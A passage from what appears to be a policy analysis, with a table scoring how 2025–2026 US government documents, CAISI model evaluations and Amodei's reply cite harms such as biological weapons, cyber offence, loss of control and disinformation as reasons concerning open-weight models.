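The scale counts a harm only when someone ties it to open weights, and a dash means the harm was not among the stated or reported reasons. The Action Plan therefore gets no score for biology, despite its section on the subject. The June order and the August framework get no score for cyber offence because they reportedly apply that concern only to closed models. The table lists CAISI's tests for Communist Party narratives under disinformation. Amodei's reply scores 1 because it names the harms without setting out a rule; the detailed proposal he made in June scored 3. Nobody in the table gave abuse imagery or fraud as a reason.

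| Document or decision | Biological weapons | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Disinformation | Reasons outside the six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | – | – | – | – | Influence abroad, as a reason for open weights |
| CAISI on DeepSeek (September 2025) | – | 2 | – | 2 | Security of users, reliance on foreign AI |
| CAISI on Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | – | 2 | – | 2 | None |
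| CAISI on GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | 2 | 2 | – | – | Security of users |
| AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 (July 2026) | – | 2 | – | – | None |
| DHS order on DeepSeek (signed July 2026) | – | – | – | – | Data security, hidden flaws |
| Amodei's reply (July 2026) | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | Authoritarian power, distillation |
| Testing framework (August 2026) | – | – | – | – | Innovation, as a reason to avoid regulation |
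| House report (November 2026) | – | – | – | – | Dependence, security of users, distillation |
| Disclosure proposal (November 2026) | – | – | – | – | Dependence |
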